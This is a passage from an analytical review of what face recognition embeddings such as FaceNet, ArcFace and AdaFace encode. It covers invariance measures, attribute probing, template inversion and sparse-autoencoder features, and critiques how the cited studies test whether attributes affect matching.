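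The map divided roughly into male and female regions, each containing one compact cluster of pictures per person. Each person's cluster split into two groups by lighting, and within each group the pictures lay in order of viewpoint, "like beads on a chain". The mapping method, t-SNE, keeps near neighbours together but can distort larger distances, so Hill and colleagues also tested the full embeddings with simple linear methods. They repeated this test on a smaller network with different training data.

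| Network | Gender correct | Lighting correct | Average error in viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 layers, 5.7 million training images | 98.2% | 95.2% | 6.3° |
| 15 layers, 0.5 million training images | 91.0% | 97.4% | 7.3° |

Both networks were trained to classify people, although Leroy and colleagues describe the network behind this result as trained with a triplet loss. The structure therefore doesn't depend on a triplet loss.

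Hill and colleagues also varied how distinctive the faces were by multiplying each face's difference from the average face by a factor. A factor of 1.25 gives a caricature, and 0.25 gives a nearly average face. At 0.25, pictures of different people clustered together if they shared the same viewpoint, lighting condition and gender. Viewing conditions had affected the embeddings all along, but the much larger differences between people had hidden this effect.

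Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, looked for the same order in about 22,000 ordinary photographs of 3,531 people. They ranked 512 perpendicular directions by how much the embeddings vary along each. Information about identity was mainly in the first 150 or so directions, gender mainly in the next 50, and viewpoint in the rest, although gender also appeared among the first ten.

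This extends the finding to real photographs, but it comes from the same group and uses the same network design and training data. Leroy and colleagues found male and female regions in FaceNet and ArcFace, which is more independent support, but only for the top level of the hierarchy. Their analysis within one person did not test whether viewpoint is nested under lighting.

### Measuring the direction of movement within one person

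Leroy and colleagues examine how the embedding moves when an attribute changes but the person stays the same. They keep the direction of the movement and discard its size. They argue that size can't be used to compare continuous attributes, because no change of hairstyle is equivalent to a given change of lighting.

One conjecture is that a network becomes invariant to an attribute by folding it up, much as crumpling a sheet of paper brings distant points together. On a crumpled sheet, short steps in the same direction along the paper can lead in different directions in space, depending on where they start. If a network has folded up age, making two similar pictures of Alice slightly older should therefore move their embeddings in unrelated directions, whereas if it has not, the embeddings should move in similar directions.

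Let $v(e)$ be the direction in which a small change of the attribute moves embedding $e$, scaled to length one. The *invariance energy* of the attribute for one person is

$$\mathcal E(\varepsilon)=\text{average of }\big[1-v(e)^\top v(e')\big]\ \text{ over embeddings } e,e' \text{ at most } \varepsilon \text{ apart}$$

In a two-dimensional example, ageing moves the first of two nearby pictures of Alice in the direction $(1,0)$. The table shows how much different movements of the second picture contribute to the energy.

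| Direction of the second picture | Relation to the first | $v^\top v'$ | Contribution to energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | Aligned | 1 | 0 |
| $(0.6,0.8)$ | Partly aligned | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| $(0,1)$ | Orthogonal (at right angles) | 0 | 1 |
| $(-1,0)$ | Opposed | −1 | 2 |

Leroy and colleagues interpret low energy as sensitivity and high energy as invariance. A single pair can contribute 2, but a disordered set of directions usually has an energy near 1, because random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly at right angles. If $\varepsilon$ is large enough to include all pairs, including each picture paired with itself, the energy equals $1-\lVert\bar v\rVert^2$, where $\bar v$ is the average of the directions, so it can't exceed 1.

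They first tested the measure on a problem with a known answer. They generated three clusters of 250 points, each point described by six numbers. The first two numbers identified the point's cluster, and the other four were random. They trained a small network to classify the points by cluster and measured the energy of each input in its 16-number internal layer. Over 30 training runs, the four random inputs had clearly higher energy than the two informative ones at every scale.

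This shows that the energy can detect inputs that a network has learned to ignore. It doesn't show that direction is a better guide than size, because changing a useless input should also move the internal layer less.

### Energies of FaceNet, ArcFace and AdaFace

For faces, Leroy and colleagues used GAN-Control to vary five attributes and ordinary image processing to vary three more. They divided each attribute's range into seven values.

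| Attribute | From | To | Made with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head angle | −45° | 45° | GAN-Control |
| Age | 15 years | 75 years | GAN-Control |
| Hair colour | Dark brown | Light blond | GAN-Control |
| Illumination | Strong light from the right | Strong light from the left | GAN-Control |
| Expression | Neutral | Wide smile | GAN-Control |
| Brightness | −50 | +50 | Image processing |
| Hue | −4 | +4 | Image processing |
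| Image quality | Blurred | Enhanced contrast | Image processing |

The seven values are 15 degrees apart for head angle and ten years apart for age. Each direction is defined by infinitesimal changes, but the researchers estimated it from three consecutive pictures, which span 30 degrees or 20 years. If the embedding follows a curved path as the attribute changes, steps this large may give only a rough estimate of the direction.

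Leroy and colleagues averaged the energy over 40 synthetic people. All three networks were most invariant to contrast and illumination and least invariant to head angle and age. They find the result for age reasonable, because a network that ignored age completely could not rely on hair colour or exact facial proportions to identify people.

FaceNet had lower energy than ArcFace and AdaFace for every attribute and scale, so by this measure it is less invariant. Training data probably isn't the main reason, because AdaFace had the same training set as FaceNet and its energies were close to ArcFace's. The difference could come from the loss, the architecture or the generator. GAN-Control was trained to keep ArcFace's measure of identity steady, so its edits may disturb ArcFace and similar networks less than FaceNet. AdaFace had slightly lower energy than ArcFace for hair colour and hue.

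The image-quality result may be partly due to how the researchers defined the attribute. The lower half of its range removes blur, and the upper half adds contrast. If these two operations move an embedding in different directions, the energy will be high even when the network responds consistently to each.

Leroy and colleagues also checked whether the energy rises when a network becomes more invariant to an attribute. They took 18-layer versions of ArcFace and AdaFace and trained copies of each further on images of 10,000 synthetic people, varying only one attribute of each person. The copy for age, for example, might be trained on images of the same person at 25, 35 and 45. For all eight attributes and both networks, the copy trained on an attribute had the highest energy for that attribute. By chance, this would happen for about one attribute in eight.

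Training on one attribute could also improve performance on others. Training on age or brightness, for instance, could improve performance on hair colour more than on head angle. ArcFace's performance on the real photographs in CelebA fell somewhat during this training. The training and test faces all came from GAN-Control, so the networks may partly have learned to ignore the way it renders an attribute.

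The researchers also tracked plain distances for AdaFace. The copy trained on an attribute had the smallest distances between pictures that differed in that attribute. Plain distance therefore passes the same check as the energy, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer the energy.

### What the energy leaves out

The energy can be misleading because it doesn't depend on how far the embedding moves. If a network's embedding is a weighted sum of attributes, ageing moves every embedding in the same direction, so the energy for age is 0 whether the weight on age is 5 or 0.000001. If the weight is exactly zero, the embedding doesn't move, and Leroy and colleagues set $v$ to zero, which gives an energy of 1. The next table uses invented numbers to compare energy and displacement for two nearby pictures.

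| Movement of first picture | Movement of second picture | Average displacement | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.01,0)$ | $(0.01,0)$ | 0.01 | 0 |
| $(0.30,0)$ | $(0,0.30)$ | 0.30 | 1 |
| None | None | 0 | 1 |

The network in the first row hardly reacts to the attribute, but it gets the score for maximum sensitivity. The networks in the other two rows get equal scores, although one doesn't react at all and the other's embeddings move as far apart as those of many pairs of pictures of one person.

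Such extreme cases may be uncommon, because real edits also change a picture in incidental ways. The following calculation, which Leroy and colleagues do not make, shows the effect. Suppose an attribute moves all of a person's embeddings by $s$ in a shared direction, and incidental changes add a movement of size $n$ in a random direction. Random directions are almost at right angles to each other and to the shared one, so

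$$\mathcal E\approx\frac{n^2}{s^2+n^2}$$

With $n=0.05$, a shared movement of 0.30 gives an energy of 0.03, and one of 0.01 gives 0.96. Small effects then get high energy simply because the incidental changes are larger than they are. This could explain why energy and distance agreed in the fine-tuning experiment. But incidental changes probably differ between attributes, since GAN-Control redraws the whole face while a brightness filter changes only the brightness. Two attributes with equally large effects could then have different energies.

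Other measures of invariance keep the size. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) defines one based on variance and one based on distance, both for changes such as rotation and scaling. Kvinge and colleagues average the embeddings of all versions of a picture, measure how far each version lies from that average, and divide by the typical distance $M$ between different pictures:

$$\mathcal E_{\text{latent}}=\frac{1}{M}\times\text{average distance of a version from its picture's average}$$

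Without $M$, a network could appear more invariant just by shrinking all its embeddings toward one point. If turning the head puts an embedding 0.3 from its average, and embeddings of different pictures are typically 1.2 apart, the measure is 0.3/1.2 = 0.25. Lower values mean more invariance.

In tests with rotated images, Kvinge and colleagues found that networks with random weights can be more invariant than trained ones. A network's embedding can stay nearly the same when the head turns because it changes little whatever the image shows. This weakens Leroy and colleagues' hypothesis that invariance across images of the same person indicates how well a network recognises faces, so invariance has to be interpreted together with accuracy.

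Keeping the size brings back the problem of units, since 15 degrees and ten years are not equivalent. One answer is to use the variation in ordinary photographs. Parde and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in each of the embedding's 512 numbers is associated with each property. On average, identity accounted for 69.1%, gender 0.45% and viewpoint 0.20%. The identity figure is inflated, because splitting this many pictures among 3,531 random groups would account for about 16% by chance, but identity still accounts for far more than viewpoint.

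Even so, a linear method could estimate head angle to within 7.35 degrees from the full embedding. The movement common to everyone is therefore small but orderly, and this kind of movement lowers the energy. Viewpoint may have a larger total effect, because the 0.20% figure excludes movements that differ in direction from person to person.

Measurements of how far embeddings move and of which direction they move both show that head angle matters, but their results differ for age. Liang and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both found that networks were more sensitive to head angle than to age. Leroy and colleagues found that age and head angle are both among the attributes to which networks are least invariant. This difference probably arises because ageing moves a person's embeddings a moderate distance in a consistent direction. The experiments also used different amounts of ageing, which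 could explain part of the disagreement.

The results for lighting are harder to interpret. Leroy and colleagues rank it among the attributes to which the networks are most invariant, but in Hill and colleagues' map, each person's images separated first by lighting and then by viewpoint. The two experiments used different lighting, and neither a direction score nor a two-dimensional map shows how far the embeddings moved.

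Real photographs can provide a more direct test if two collections show the same people and differ in one attribute. Öztürk and Marcel (2026) use such pairs in *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition*. One pair compares frontal pictures of 500 people with a mix of frontal and profile pictures of the same people, so a difference in how tightly each person's embeddings cluster comes from pose. They trained 180 networks and found that people in the training set form different clusters from strangers. This difference shrinks as the number of people in training grows, and differences in pose, age, image quality or ethnicity between collections can exaggerate it. Measurements of how far an attribute moves an embedding should therefore use people the network has never seen, because training may have drawn the embeddings of people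 in the training set unusually close together.

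## Why an attribute stored in the embedding need not be used for matching

An embedding *encodes* an attribute, such as wearing glasses, if someone can infer the attribute from the embedding alone. Researchers usually test this by training a classifier on some people's embeddings and checking whether it can predict from other people's embeddings who is wearing glasses. Even if it can, glasses may have almost no effect on whom the system recognises, because a classifier and a matching system use the numbers in the embedding differently.

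For example, one can estimate image quality from the length of AdaFace's raw vector, but the system scales the vector to length one before comparing faces, so the original length does not affect the similarity score.

Information in the vector's direction can't disappear so completely, because the cosine adds up products over all 512 numbers. It gives no direction special weight, so how much an attribute affects the cosine depends on how far the attribute moves the embedding. A classifier can detect even a very small shift caused by glasses, because it can use only the direction in which glasses move embeddings.

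A simple model shows how large the difference can be between storing an attribute and using it for matching. Suppose, as in the earlier example of gender, that glasses shift an otherwise random embedding by $s$ along one direction and their absence shifts it by $s$ in the opposite direction. If Alice wears glasses in only one of two photographs, this direction contributes $-s^2$ to their similarity instead of $s^2$, a loss of $2s^2$.

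| Shift $s$ | Faces the classifier gets right | Similarity lost if only one photograph shows glasses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 87% | 0.005 |
| 0.10 | 99% | 0.02 |
| 0.20 | over 99.9% | 0.08 |
| 0.30 | over 99.9% | 0.18 |

For comparison, *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026) reports that ArcFace similarities between photographs of the same celebrity average 0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.17. With a shift of 0.10, a classifier would hardly ever be wrong about whether a person is wearing glasses, yet putting them on would lower the similarity by only about an eighth of that standard deviation. Invariance energy doesn't distinguish the rows of the table either, because it doesn't depend on how far the embedding moves.

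### What a classifier can read

In *Beyond Identity*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) made the first broad survey of what face embeddings encode. They trained a neural network to predict 113 attributes (40 from CelebA and 73 from LFW) from FaceNet and ArcFace embeddings, and tested it on people who were not in the training data. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to faces with and without an attribute, so guessing scores 50% even if the attribute is rare. The table shows some of the CelebA results.

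| Attribute | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| Bald | 95.7% | 94.0% |
| Wearing a hat | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| Eyeglasses | 97.3% | 90.6% |
| Young | 85.5% | 83.6% |
| Smiling | 80.1% | 71.7% |
| Pointy nose | 71.7% | 69.3% |
| Oval face | 63.4% | 61.9% |

Terhörst and colleagues called 39 of the 113 attributes easily predictable because accuracy exceeded 90%. Another 35 passed 90% only on the half of the faces about which the classifier was most confident, and the remaining 39 did not pass it even on that half. These categories appear to be based on the better of the two networks' results. For example, "Asian" counts as easy in LFW although accuracy with ArcFace was 66.2%.

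Hats, glasses and hairstyles were easier to predict from the embedding than the shape of the nose or face. This was surprising because a face recognition network is supposed to disregard things that people can change. But training only has to make the effect of a hat small compared with the differences between people, and a classifier can still detect a small effect. Labels such as "pointy nose" are also vaguer than "wearing a hat", which probably lowers their scores.

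A low score doesn't show that the embedding lacks the information, as Terhörst and colleagues point out. In their tests, ArcFace's accuracy on gender was 98.4% with CelebA but 83.9% with LFW, and its accuracy on hats fell from 92.8% to 67.9%, even though the network was the same. They attribute ArcFace's weaker results partly to LFW having fewer labels, about half of which they had discarded as unreliable.

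A high score can also be misleading, because a classifier can predict one attribute from another. Hardly any men in CelebA wear lipstick, so the 91.4% accuracy in predicting lipstick from ArcFace embeddings probably comes partly from gender.

Rubab and colleagues used CLIP instead of attribute labels. CLIP is a model trained on captioned pictures from the web, and it represents pictures and text in the same space. They calculated one linear map from a face recognition network's space to CLIP's, using both models' embeddings of the same photographs. They could then search a collection of face embeddings with a phrase such as "a person wearing eyeglasses".

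Each search received a score from 0 to 1 based on how near the top of the results the correct faces came. On CelebA, searches of the mapped embeddings averaged between 0.46 and 0.56, depending on the face network and the version of the text model. Searches of the text models' own picture embeddings averaged between 0.51 and 0.57. With a random map of the same size, the average was 0.20, no better than chance. This control rules out the possibility that the text model or the search method produced the result without information from the face embedding.

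### Turning an embedding back into a face

*Template inversion*, an alternative to a classifier, uses a trained decoder to generate an image of a face from an embedding. Plesh, Križaj and colleagues (2024) used a decoder in *Discovering Interpretable Feature Directions in the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* to see how the face changes when its embedding moves in a particular direction.

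To find embedding directions for one part of the face, they pasted the nose, eyes or lower face of one person into pictures of others and computed the embeddings. From each embedding they subtracted the host face's average over all pasted parts, which left mainly the effect of the pasted part. They then looked for the directions in which these differences varied most and decoded embeddings at several points along each one.

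In all three networks Plesh and colleagues tested, the leading direction for the nose changed its length, followed by the prominence of its bridge and its width. For the eyes, the leading direction made them more or less sunken, and the next two changed eyebrow thickness and iris colour. For the lower face, facial hair came first, ahead of the cheekbones and the distance from nose to mouth. Plesh and colleagues find the facial hair result worrying because men often change their facial hair.

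This ranking comes closer to measuring use than a classifier's accuracy does, because it depends on how far the embedding moves. But it also depends on the 163 photographs that supplied the parts. If beards varied more than cheekbones in those photographs, facial hair would rank higher even in a network that responded equally to both. Plesh and colleagues judged the directions by eye and did not test whether moving along them changed any matches.

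For head angle, the researchers subtracted the average embedding of frontal faces from the average embedding of faces turned by a given angle. Adding the difference to a new embedding turned the decoded face in two networks but had a weaker effect in ArcFace. The researchers suggest that ArcFace may be more robust to pose. Alternatively, ArcFace's decoder, which its developers trained separately, may reproduce pose less accurately. The averages for five head angles lay along a horseshoe-shaped curve, so no single straight direction describes a turning head well. Accordingly, a direction fitted by linear regression turned the head as intended in only one of the three networks.

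A decoded face can also have the right attributes without resembling the right person. When Rubab and colleagues sent mapped embeddings to general-purpose decoders, the resulting faces matched the originals on 76% to 83% of seven attributes, as scored by CLIP, compared with 58% to 63% for the controls. But the decoders did not preserve identity. Even faces decoded from CLIP's own embedding of a photograph had a similarity of only 0.10 to 0.17 to the original, compared with the 0.08 typical of two strangers.

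### Breaking an embedding into sparse features

An embedding has 512 numbers, but faces differ in many more ways than that, so each number probably helps to represent several attributes at once. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate them. It is a small neural network that rewrites each embedding $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$x\approx b+\sum_{n=1}^{N}z_n d_n$$

Each $d_n$ is a fixed vector of 512 numbers, $b$ is a constant vector, and $z_n$ measures how strongly feature $n$ is active for this face. Training makes the sum resemble the embedding while keeping most of the $z_n$ at zero. Training does not assign meanings to the features, so researchers look at the pictures that activate a feature most and try to name what those pictures share.

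Rot, Jutreša and colleagues (2025), in *FaceMINT*, trained sparse autoencoders with 65,536 features on two networks, AdaFace and the transformer SwinFace. They inspected a sample of 200 features from each autoencoder and named a feature only if two examiners agreed on what it represented. The features they named for AdaFace included infants, baseball caps, older men with beards and the bindi, a dot that some South Asian women wear on the forehead. For SwinFace they included eyeglasses, squinting and an obstructed mouth. SwinFace's developers also trained it to estimate age, expression and other attributes, so finding such attributes in its features is less surprising.

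Relatively few features had an obvious meaning, and other people did not always see the meaning the examiners saw. In a survey of 89 people, 98.9% described the pictures for "caricatures, comics" in similar terms, but only 24.7% did so for "squinting" and 16.9% for "large forehead".

Rot and colleagues checked the features' names by editing photographs to remove each attribute, for example by adding hair to a bald person. They then measured the corresponding feature's activity and the similarity between the original and edited embeddings.

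| Edit | Feature activity before | Feature activity after | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove eyeglasses | 0.17 | 0.002 | 0.88 |
| Add hair to bald men | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Remove beards from older men | 1.67 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Remove baseball caps | 1.52 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Remove the bindi | 1.73 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

The features respond to the attributes their names describe, which is good evidence that the networks encode those attributes. Rot and colleagues note that the similarities exceed the match thresholds (0.25 for AdaFace and 0.20 for SwinFace), so the networks still recognise the edited faces. But comparing a picture with an edited copy of itself is an easy test, because the similarity starts at 1. Removing a small dot from the forehead lowered the similarity by 0.42 on average, and a drop that large could matter when comparing two ordinary photographs. Most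 edits involved only 16 pictures, and editing may have changed more than the intended attribute.

The number of active features usually fell by about one after an edit. The paper concludes from this that the edit switches off the named feature and leaves the others on, but the count alone can't show that, because some features may have switched off while others switched on. A similarity of 0.58 means that the embedding turned by about 55 degrees, and one of roughly 940 active features is unlikely to have caused all of that change.

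### Making an embedding bald

In *SCOUT*, Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026) automated the search for named features and then edited the embedding directly. They used four networks: a convolutional AdaFace, a transformer AdaFace, a 100-layer ArcFace, and a Swin transformer trained with another angular-margin loss. For each network, they trained a sparse autoencoder on about 17 million embeddings. Each autoencoder had 8,192 features, with an average of 32 active at a time.

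To find a feature for "bald", they had CLIP score the training pictures against three phrases for baldness, such as "hairless head", and three for its absence, such as "thick hair". They took the 1,024 pictures with the highest scores and the 1,024 with the lowest, and calculated each feature's *selectivity*:

$$S_n=r_n^+-r_n^-$$

Here $r_n^+$ is the share of pictures of bald people that activate feature $n$, and $r_n^-$ is the share of pictures of people with hair that do. A feature that is active for 80% of the bald faces and 5% of the others has a selectivity of 0.75. For each of the ten most selective features, Todorov and colleagues collected the 10,000 faces, all of different people, that activated it most. They kept a feature only if CLIP classified at least 80% of those faces as bald. The selectivity of the features they chose ranged from 0.57 to 0.79 across the four networks.

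They then moved an embedding toward baldness by adding a multiple of the feature's dictionary vector and scaling the result back to length one:

$$x'(\alpha)=\frac{x+\alpha\tilde d_n}{\lVert x+\alpha\tilde d_n\rVert}$$

Here $\tilde d_n$ is $d_n$ scaled to unit length, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. A decoder generated an image from each edited embedding, and CLIP scored the image for baldness using phrases that had not been used to choose the feature. Over 100 LFW embeddings, an edit with $\alpha = 0.4$ raised the score, which runs from 0 to 1, by between 0.28 and 0.53 depending on the network.

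The method also found features for less common descriptions, including long red hair, singing and a dot on the forehead. For four other concepts, including sunglasses and a grey beard, Todorov and colleagues used a second, independently trained decoder to turn the edited ArcFace embeddings into images. The images from both decoders showed the intended change, though to different degrees. This makes it less likely that the effect is an artifact of one decoder, although CLIP was used both to choose the features and to score the results.

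The experiment tested whether edits affect matching by moving one embedding in each LFW pair along each of the 8,192 features, at strength 1. The threshold stayed at the value where 1% of unedited pairs of different people match. The table shows the share of same-person pairs that failed to match.

| Network | No edit | Average over features | Worst feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace, convolutional | 0.33% | 0.43% | 0.67% |
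| AdaFace, transformer | 0.23% | 0.41% | 0.73% |
| Swin transformer | 0.20% | 0.41% | 0.67% |
| ArcFace, 100 layers | 0.27% | 0.42% | 0.63% |

The largest increase was 0.50 percentage points. The standard LFW test has 3,000 same-person pairs, so that amounts to about 15 more missed matches.

Todorov and colleagues also compared their edits with StyleCLIP and W+ Adapter, which edit the picture and then pass it through the face recognition network. Each cell shows the method's largest average rise in the attribute's score, followed by the similarity between the edited and unedited embeddings.

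| Attribute | SCOUT | StyleCLIP | W+ Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 0.92, 0.91 | 0.96, 0.49 | 0.88, 0.55 |
| Smiling | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.92, 0.63 | 0.96, 0.47 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.93, 0.90 | 0.93, 0.71 | 0.96, 0.66 |
| East Asian | 0.53, 0.76 | 0.71, 0.12 | 0.69, 0.46 |

For eyeglasses, SCOUT and StyleCLIP raised the score equally, but SCOUT's embedding stayed much closer to the original. This might mean that matching makes little use of the eyeglasses feature.

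### Why a high similarity doesn't show that matching ignores an attribute

The similarity after an edit of this kind follows almost entirely from its strength. Let $u$ be any vector of length one at right angles to the embedding $x$. Adding $\alpha u$ gives a vector of length $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$, and its dot product with $x$ is still 1, so

$$\cos(x',x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}$$

The formula doesn't depend on what $u$ represents. In 512 dimensions, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to a given embedding, so the formula should hold approximately for most features and for random directions. The right-hand column lists similarities from Todorov and colleagues' worked examples.

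| Strength $\alpha$ | Any perpendicular direction | Reported similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.995 (smiling) |
| 0.2 | 0.981 | 0.980 to 0.981 (bald) |
| 0.3 | 0.958 | 0.957 (sunglasses) |
| 0.4 | 0.928 | 0.925 to 0.930 (bald) |
| 0.6 | 0.857 | 0.860 (grey beard) |
| 1.0 | 0.707 | none given |

SCOUT's similarity of 0.90 after adding eyeglasses therefore reflects only the length of the step the researchers chose, a strength of about 0.48. It doesn't measure how the network responds to glasses, because the result is never fed to the network. StyleCLIP's figure of 0.71 does measure the network's response to a picture with glasses, including anything else the edit changed, so the two figures are not comparable.

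The same arithmetic explains most of the outcome of the test on LFW pairs, although that test looks more direct. If the added direction is also unrelated to the second photograph, an edit of strength 1 multiplies the pair's similarity by 0.71. Two LFW photographs of the same person typically have an ArcFace similarity of about 0.71, so the edit lowers it to about 0.50, which is still far above a threshold such as 0.25. Hardly any direction could cause many failures on pairs this easy to match.

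A meaningless edit that is harmless on easy photographs can cause many missed matches on harder ones, where same-person similarities are closer to the threshold. For ArcFace on celebrity photographs, Rubab and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.49 for the same person, with a spread of 0.17, and 0.08 for strangers, with a spread of 0.12. If similarities followed bell curves with these values, a threshold that lets 1% of strangers match would be about 0.36, and the system would miss about 22% of same-person pairs. Adding an unrelated direction at strength 1 would lower the average same-person similarity to 0.35 and raise the misses to about 54%. Real similarities don't follow bell curves exactly, so these percentages are rough.

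Todorov and colleagues report no control with random directions. The formula can replace that control for similarity scores, but missed matches would need an actual test, because the worst of 8,192 directions will seem somewhat harmful by chance even if none is special. A random control would also strengthen their evidence of encoding, since a random direction should not make decoded faces bald.

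They also edited only one embedding in each pair. If two strangers' embeddings are at right angles and both receive the same perpendicular direction at strength $\alpha$, their similarity rises from 0 to

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{1+\alpha^2}$$

At strength 1 the score is 0.5, enough for the strangers to match at the thresholds that Rot and colleagues used. At the strength of the eyeglasses edit it is 0.19. The score therefore responds to the added direction, whatever that direction represents. Todorov and colleagues don't report how many strangers match after editing, so their results can't show such false matches.

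Whether glasses affect matching in practice depends on how far real glasses move an embedding along the feature, and in which other directions they move it. A tester could measure both on pairs of photographs taken with and without glasses. The searches that ranked eyeglasses first among five attributes passed altered pictures through the network, so their results reflect all of this movement.

The sparse features also leave out much of the embedding. The similarity between an embedding and its reconstruction from the active features averaged 0.77 for ArcFace and 0.83 for the Swin transformer, with the two AdaFace networks in between. These values correspond to angles of 34 to 40 degrees, so roughly a third of the embedding's squared length lies outside the reconstruction. A list of a face's active features is therefore an incomplete account of what the network compares, and the missing part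 may include details that distinguish one person from another. The edits aren't distorted, because they start from the original embedding. Rot and colleagues used autoencoders with eight times as many features and several hundred active at once. These reconstructed embeddings almost perfectly, but most of the features the researchers inspected had no clear meaning.

### Removing an attribute and measuring recognition

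A more direct test of whether matching needs an attribute is to remove the information and measure how much worse matching becomes. Öztürk and colleagues did this for gender. When they limited a classifier's accuracy on gender to 52.5%, close to chance, their method still matched 82.4% of same-person pairs. Most matches therefore don't need gender information that a classifier can detect.

The loss in matching accuracy also depends on how well the method removes the attribute without damaging anything else. At the same limit on gender prediction, the best earlier method matched only 76.7% of the pairs. That method itself caused the extra loss, so a loss after removal is best read as an upper limit on how much matching needed the attribute.

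*The Good, the Better, and the Best* trained a Swin transformer on about 252,000 photographs to recognise people, and added small classifiers that predict attributes from the embedding. For the attributes it aimed to keep, training adjusted the network to make them easier to predict. For those it aimed to suppress, it reversed the sign of the adjustment, so that the network changed to make them harder to predict while the classifiers were still trained to predict them.

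The 19 attributes fall into five groups: the eye region, mouth, nose, hair and accessories. The table gives accuracy on pairs of photographs, both averaged over five tests and for the one test that compares pictures of children with each other.

| Training | Average accuracy | Pairs of children |
|---|---|---|
| Identity labels only | 84.13% | 79.35% |
| Predict eye region, mouth and nose | 84.66% | 80.50% |
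| The same, and suppress accessories | 84.74% | 80.30% |
| The same, and suppress hair | 84.04% | 78.35% |

Suppressing accessories raised average accuracy by 0.08 percentage points, and suppressing hair lowered it by 0.62. The authors conclude that information about accessories can interfere with recognition and that the network relies on hair. The gain from suppressing accessories is too small to be strong evidence, especially since the paper gives only one result for each setting and accuracy fell on two of the five tests. The loss from suppressing hair is larger, but about two-thirds of it comes from the pairs of children, and accuracy rose slightly on one of the other tests.

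The experiment also provides little evidence about eyeglasses. "Accessories" covers only hats and earrings, and the authors placed eyeglasses in the eye region, so the network learned to encode glasses more clearly. Predicting the eye region alone raised average accuracy from 84.13% to 84.65%, but that group also includes eyebrows and bags under the eyes, which may account for the gain.

The paper doesn't report whether a newly trained classifier, like the one Öztürk and colleagues used, could still read hair or accessories from the finished embeddings. The result also doesn't show how much an existing network relies on hair, because retraining produces a different network, which may have learned to use other features in place of those it lost.

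The authors suspect that people in these collections tend to keep the same hair from one photograph to the next, which would explain why hair labels alone predict matches so well. A network that relies on hair will do well on such photographs but may do worse at an airport, where a traveller's passport picture can be ten years old.
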